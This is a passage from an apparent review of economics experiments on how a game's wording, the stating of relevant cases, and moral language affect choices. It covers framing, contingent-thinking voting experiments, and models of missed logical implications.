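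Ellingsen and colleagues found a clear effect of the game's name when players chose at the same time, but no effect when they took turns, even among those who moved second. The effect also vanished in the simultaneous game when a program chose the opponent's action and the opponent did not know which game it was. In another experiment, they found no support for the idea that players cooperate to look good to the other person.

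This is the best evidence that names affect play through beliefs, but the simultaneous and sequential games belonged to separate experiments, and there could be an effect on second movers too small to detect. Ellingsen and colleagues also acknowledge that players may expect others to have preferences that depend on the name. Preferences about wording would then still matter, but as something players attribute to each other.

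Later results are mixed. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) collects the experiments, including these comparisons between a cooperative name for the game and a commercial or tax-related one. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. The differences are in percentage points, based on the share of choices that were cooperative or, for public goods games, the share of their starting money that players contributed.

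| Year | Game | Players | Names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Prisoner's dilemma, seven rounds | 48 | Community, Wall Street | +34.6 |
| 2009 | Public goods, one round | 93 | Community, Stock Exchange | −0.5 |
| 2012 | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 448 | Community, Wall Street | +18.5 |
| 2014 | Public goods, one round | 528 | Teamwork, Paying Taxes | +8.7 |
| 2015 | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 52 | Community, Banker | −8.9 |
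| 2020 | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 204 | Community, Stock Exchange | +10.7 |

The collection lists only the 2004 and 2012 differences as statistically significant. The 2014 result was just short of significance, and the collection gives no significance level for the others.

Exceptions to this pattern help identify its cause. In a 2011 experiment with 117 players, the Community name did not raise contributions. Ellingsen and colleagues attributed this to the players' low opinion of their own community. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports higher contributions under the Wall Street name in a repeated game where some players moved before others. If the word "community" simply made cooperation more attractive, contributions should not have been lower under the Community name. The difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected others to do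 and what they thought others expected. Statistical controls are weaker evidence than the sequential game, though, because people may report whatever beliefs justify their choices.

The 2023 study also included a test with 188 people, using the names Community, Wall Street and Environment as well as no name. Players in groups of four received 20 points each, and every point in the pot returned 0.4 points to each member. They also stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, so these answers did not depend on what they expected the others to give. The name did not change these answers, but it did not change what players gave in the single-round game either, so there was no effect there to explain. Over ten further rounds, players gave more under the Community name than under the Wall Street name. A separate measure of how much each person cared about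 others predicted contributions best under the Community name, so a name may also affect how far people act on preferences they already have.

### Cases stated and cases left to infer

A game's description can spell out the case that matters or leave the player to find it. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) studied this with a vote. The player knows how many of the ten balls in a jar are red and how many are blue. Software picks one ball at random. The player votes Red or Blue without seeing the ball, and two computers cast votes that depend on its colour. If the ball is red, both computers vote Red. If it is blue, each votes Blue with a known probability and otherwise Red. The player earns $2 if the majority names the right colour.

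She should vote Blue even if nine of the ten balls are red. When the ball is red, the computers already form a majority for Red, so her vote changes nothing. Her vote matters only when the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the ball is blue.

Esponda and Vespa's 2012 working paper reports that 19% of the 60 players without feedback were voting correctly and consistently by the fortieth of 45 rounds, compared with 47% of the 58 players who saw the result of every round. Most of the others followed the more common colour in the jar, the colour the computers were more likely to choose, or a mixture of the two.

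A further 58 players saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and 78% of them voted correctly when the computers disagreed. Those who did so then advised someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes, and 79% of them gave the wrong advice. Most players who could draw the conclusion from a disagreement they saw failed to draw it when they had to imagine the disagreement.

Changed beliefs cannot explain these errors, because every player knew the rules the computers followed. Confusion about the instructions is also unlikely. Esponda and Vespa's online appendix reports that about 90% of players answered the test questions correctly when correct answers were rewarded, and that 59 players who faced the same jar and voting rule in every round did no better than those who faced a new combination each time. But seeing the votes gives a player new information, so this experiment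 changes more than the wording.

Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, changed only the wording. In their new vote, the jar holds seven white balls and three black ones. Both computers vote White if the ball is white. If it is black, one votes White and the other Black. One group just voted. A second group read what they would earn if their vote made no difference, and then chose a vote for the case in which it did. Neither group saw the ball or the computers' votes before voting. In the first group, 84.8% mistakenly chose White, compared with 46% in the second.

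They did the same with an auction in which the higher bidder wins and receives $5.50 minus the other bid, while the loser receives $3. The rival, a computer, bids $0.50, $4.50 or $8.50. If it bids $4.50, a player who bids $5 or more wins but receives $1 instead of $3. Under the usual wording, 32.3% of players bid $5 or more, compared with 12.9% when the question concerned only the case where the rival bids $4.50.

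The third problem came from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. The player bets on red or yellow. A blue ball pays the same whichever she picks, $10 in one question and nothing in the other. Changing the prize for blue should not affect her choice between red and yellow, yet 57.7% of players switched. Only 27.8% did when they were asked to choose for the case where the ball is not blue. Reversals in one version of the Allais paradox also fell, from 50% to 25.4%. In the version described in the previous section, they rose from 19.1% to 28.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

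Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a player who would choose an option on learning that some event has happened should also choose it without learning anything, provided her options all pay the same if the event has not happened. When 131 people answered five problems under both wordings, between 19.9% (the auction) and 72.5% (the urn) violated the principle by giving different answers to the two wordings.

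Results from a third wording suggest that people can know which case matters and still not use that knowledge when they vote. Esponda and Vespa told 71 people outright that their vote counted only if the computers disagreed, listed the payoffs in the other cases, and then asked for a vote. Of these, 77.5% still chose White, which is statistically indistinguishable from 84.8%. Players improved substantially only when the question made them choose as if the computers had disagreed. The earlier experiment had a similar result. Among 76 players who were still voting wrongly, 62 correctly answered that their vote could not change the majority if the ball was red, but only 5 of the 76 then began to vote correctly.

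Esponda and Vespa think difficulty is a likelier cause than a dislike of reasoning case by case, because people who prefer to keep the whole picture in mind could also do so under the new wording. They do not regard the matter as settled. In the vote and the auction, nobody who wants more money has a reason to choose the worse option. The urn is less clear, because a player may dislike unknown probabilities, and 13% of those who saw both wordings were inconsistent only under the new wording.

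It is also uncertain how far the difficulty extends. In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found that many people in several jury-voting games behaved as if they had asked when their vote would matter, but that most failed to do so in another variation. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) divides the task into drawing conclusions from news that has not arrived and comparing several pieces of news that might arrive.

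### Finding missed implications from bets

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, treat such errors as missed implications between statements and show how to identify them from a player's choices. The player ranks bets that each pay a fixed prize if at least one statement on a list is true. She perceives that φ implies ψ if adding φ to any list that contains ψ never makes the bet more valuable to her. If she thinks ψ is true whenever φ is, she sees no new way to win when φ is added.

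In the example of the two diners, let φ be p, "diner 2 is messy", and let ψ be the equivalent but longer formula (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q). If diner 1 would pay extra to have p added to a bet on ψ, she does not see that p implies ψ. She may still see that ψ implies p, which a second pair of bets would test. Lipman's method also derives states from choices, but it concerns only whether a person recognises that two sets of statements are equivalent.

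If an agent's ranking of bets is transitive, and she is indifferent between a bet and itself, there is a state space and an interpretation in which the event for φ lies inside the event for ψ exactly when she perceives that φ implies ψ. Some of these states may be impossible worlds. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin also show that there is always a largest such state space and, when she distinguishes only finitely many classes of bets, a smallest one. Any choice of states in between fits her bets equally well.

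Bets can also distinguish between two explanations of the same mistake. In a 1983 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and 85% judged "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, while others may have taken "and" to mean "or", as in "he invited friends and colleagues". An experimenter could offer each of them a bet on the longer sentence, then add "Linda is a bank teller" as another way to win. The addition would make the bet more valuable to people who read "bank teller" narrowly, because it covers a new case, but not to people who read "and" as "or", because their bet already covered it.

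In one version of the voting experiment, the ball is equally likely to be red or blue, and the player gets a hint that is right two times in three. Suppose she treats "my vote decides the result" as unrelated to the colour. After a red hint, she thinks red is twice as likely as blue, even in cases where her vote decides, so she votes Red. She has missed the implication that if her vote decides, the ball is blue. To test this, an experimenter could offer her a bet on "the ball is blue" and then add "my vote decides" as another way to win. If she thinks the addition makes the bet more valuable, she has missed the implication.

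A player can overcome such an error in two ways. She can learn a fact, such as how the computers voted, which removes states from her model. Or she can realise that one statement implies another, which may leave all her states in place but change which statements are true in them. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin think players in the sequential vote do both, first seeing that the computers disagreed and then realising that this makes their own vote decisive.

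The model also covers options with several prizes. Someone who misses implications may think that two statements promising different payments can both be true, so she cannot tell what an option would pay. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin assume she prefers one option to another only if the worst outcome she thinks possible from it is better than the best she thinks possible from the other. Suppose an object is worth $4 to her in an auction where the winner pays the rival's bid, which is $2. If she does not see that the price is independent of her own bid, she thinks she might pay anything from $2 to $4 after winning with a bid of $4, and anything from $2 to $3 after winning with a bid of $3. She has no clear reason to prefer the higher bid, although bidding her true value is never worse. This explains why she may fail to choose the best bid but does not predict which bid she will make.

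Experimenters have yet to carry out the proposed bets, which face two difficulties. Offering a bet on "my vote decides" draws attention to the case the player may have neglected. And the 62 players who knew that their vote could not matter if the ball was red might well bet correctly and still vote wrongly. The bets measure which implications a person recognises when betting, but her vote also depends on whether she thinks to use them. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) proposes another definition of flawed hypothetical reasoning in terms of choices, and shows that anyone who fits it violates a version of the sure-thing principle.

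### The case for preferences over language

In *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc argue that preferences over money, including money for other people, cannot explain how people play. They conclude that a person's utility must depend on how her actions are described. Their best evidence comes from situations where only one person still has a choice to make.

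In the trade-off game, one person chooses between an equal division of money among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. More people chose the larger total when the experimenters called it "more generous", and more chose the equal division when it was called "more fair". In the ultimatum game, a responder can turn down an offer, which leaves both sides with nothing. Responders did so more often when the option was worded "rejecting the proposer's offer" than "reducing the proposer's payoff". In the dictator game, one person divides money with another who has no say, and morally loaded words in the instructions affected how much people gave. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that when recipients could choose which instructions the dictator read, a significant proportion picked wording likely to earn them more.

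The table shows which explanations could account for a difference in each kind of experiment.

| Experiment | Valued wording | Changed beliefs about others' actions | Missed equivalence | Difference found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed game, simultaneous choices | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Often |
| Renamed game, second mover | Possible | Ruled out | Unlikely | No |
| Vote with programmed computers, relevant case stated or not | Unlikely | Ruled out | Possible | Yes |
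| Moral words, nobody else left to choose | Possible | Ruled out | Unlikely | Yes |

Some of the other evidence in the review is weaker. In a 2007 experiment by John List, the dictator had $10 and the recipient $5. When dictators could give up to $5, about 70% gave something, most often $2.50. When they could also take $1, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. Preferences over final amounts of money cannot explain this, but List changed the available options rather than the wording. Other experiments change only the description, presenting the dictator's choice as taking instead of giving, but several failed to reproduce the greater generosity that earlier ones had found.

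The strongest objection is that words matter because of what people learn from them. Ellingsen and colleagues explain the effect of renaming a game by what players expect of each other, without needing preferences that depend on context. The objection also extends to the dictator game, where the dictator may learn from a word like "steal" which choice people consider wrong. She may care about doing the right thing and use the wording only as evidence of what that is. The review supports this reading, since it reports that the effect of moral words on dictators follows their judgements of what is morally right. Superficial labels, by contrast, had no such effect on dictators in a 2012 experiment that the 2023 study cites.

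If this objection is right, people do not value the language itself, but preferences over money alone still cannot explain their choices. A dictator who gives more because she thinks keeping the money is wrong cares about something besides the amounts. A theorist could write her utility in terms of money and rightness, and let the wording affect only her beliefs about what is right. An experimenter could test whether people value the wording itself by showing them both descriptions before they choose. Everyone would then have the same information, so if the words only provide information, the description on the button should no longer affect what people choose.

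A theory of preferences over language can also fit any result if the theorist chooses the utilities after seeing it. Ellingsen and colleagues quote the economist Colin Camerer, who wrote in 2003 that "the key step is figuring out what general principles" lie behind such effects. Capraro, Halpern and Perc suggest that sentiment analysis, which uses a computer to estimate how positive or negative a text is, could help explain where the utilities come from. If researchers used scores computed before an experiment to predict how much people would give under each set of instructions, the results could contradict the theory.
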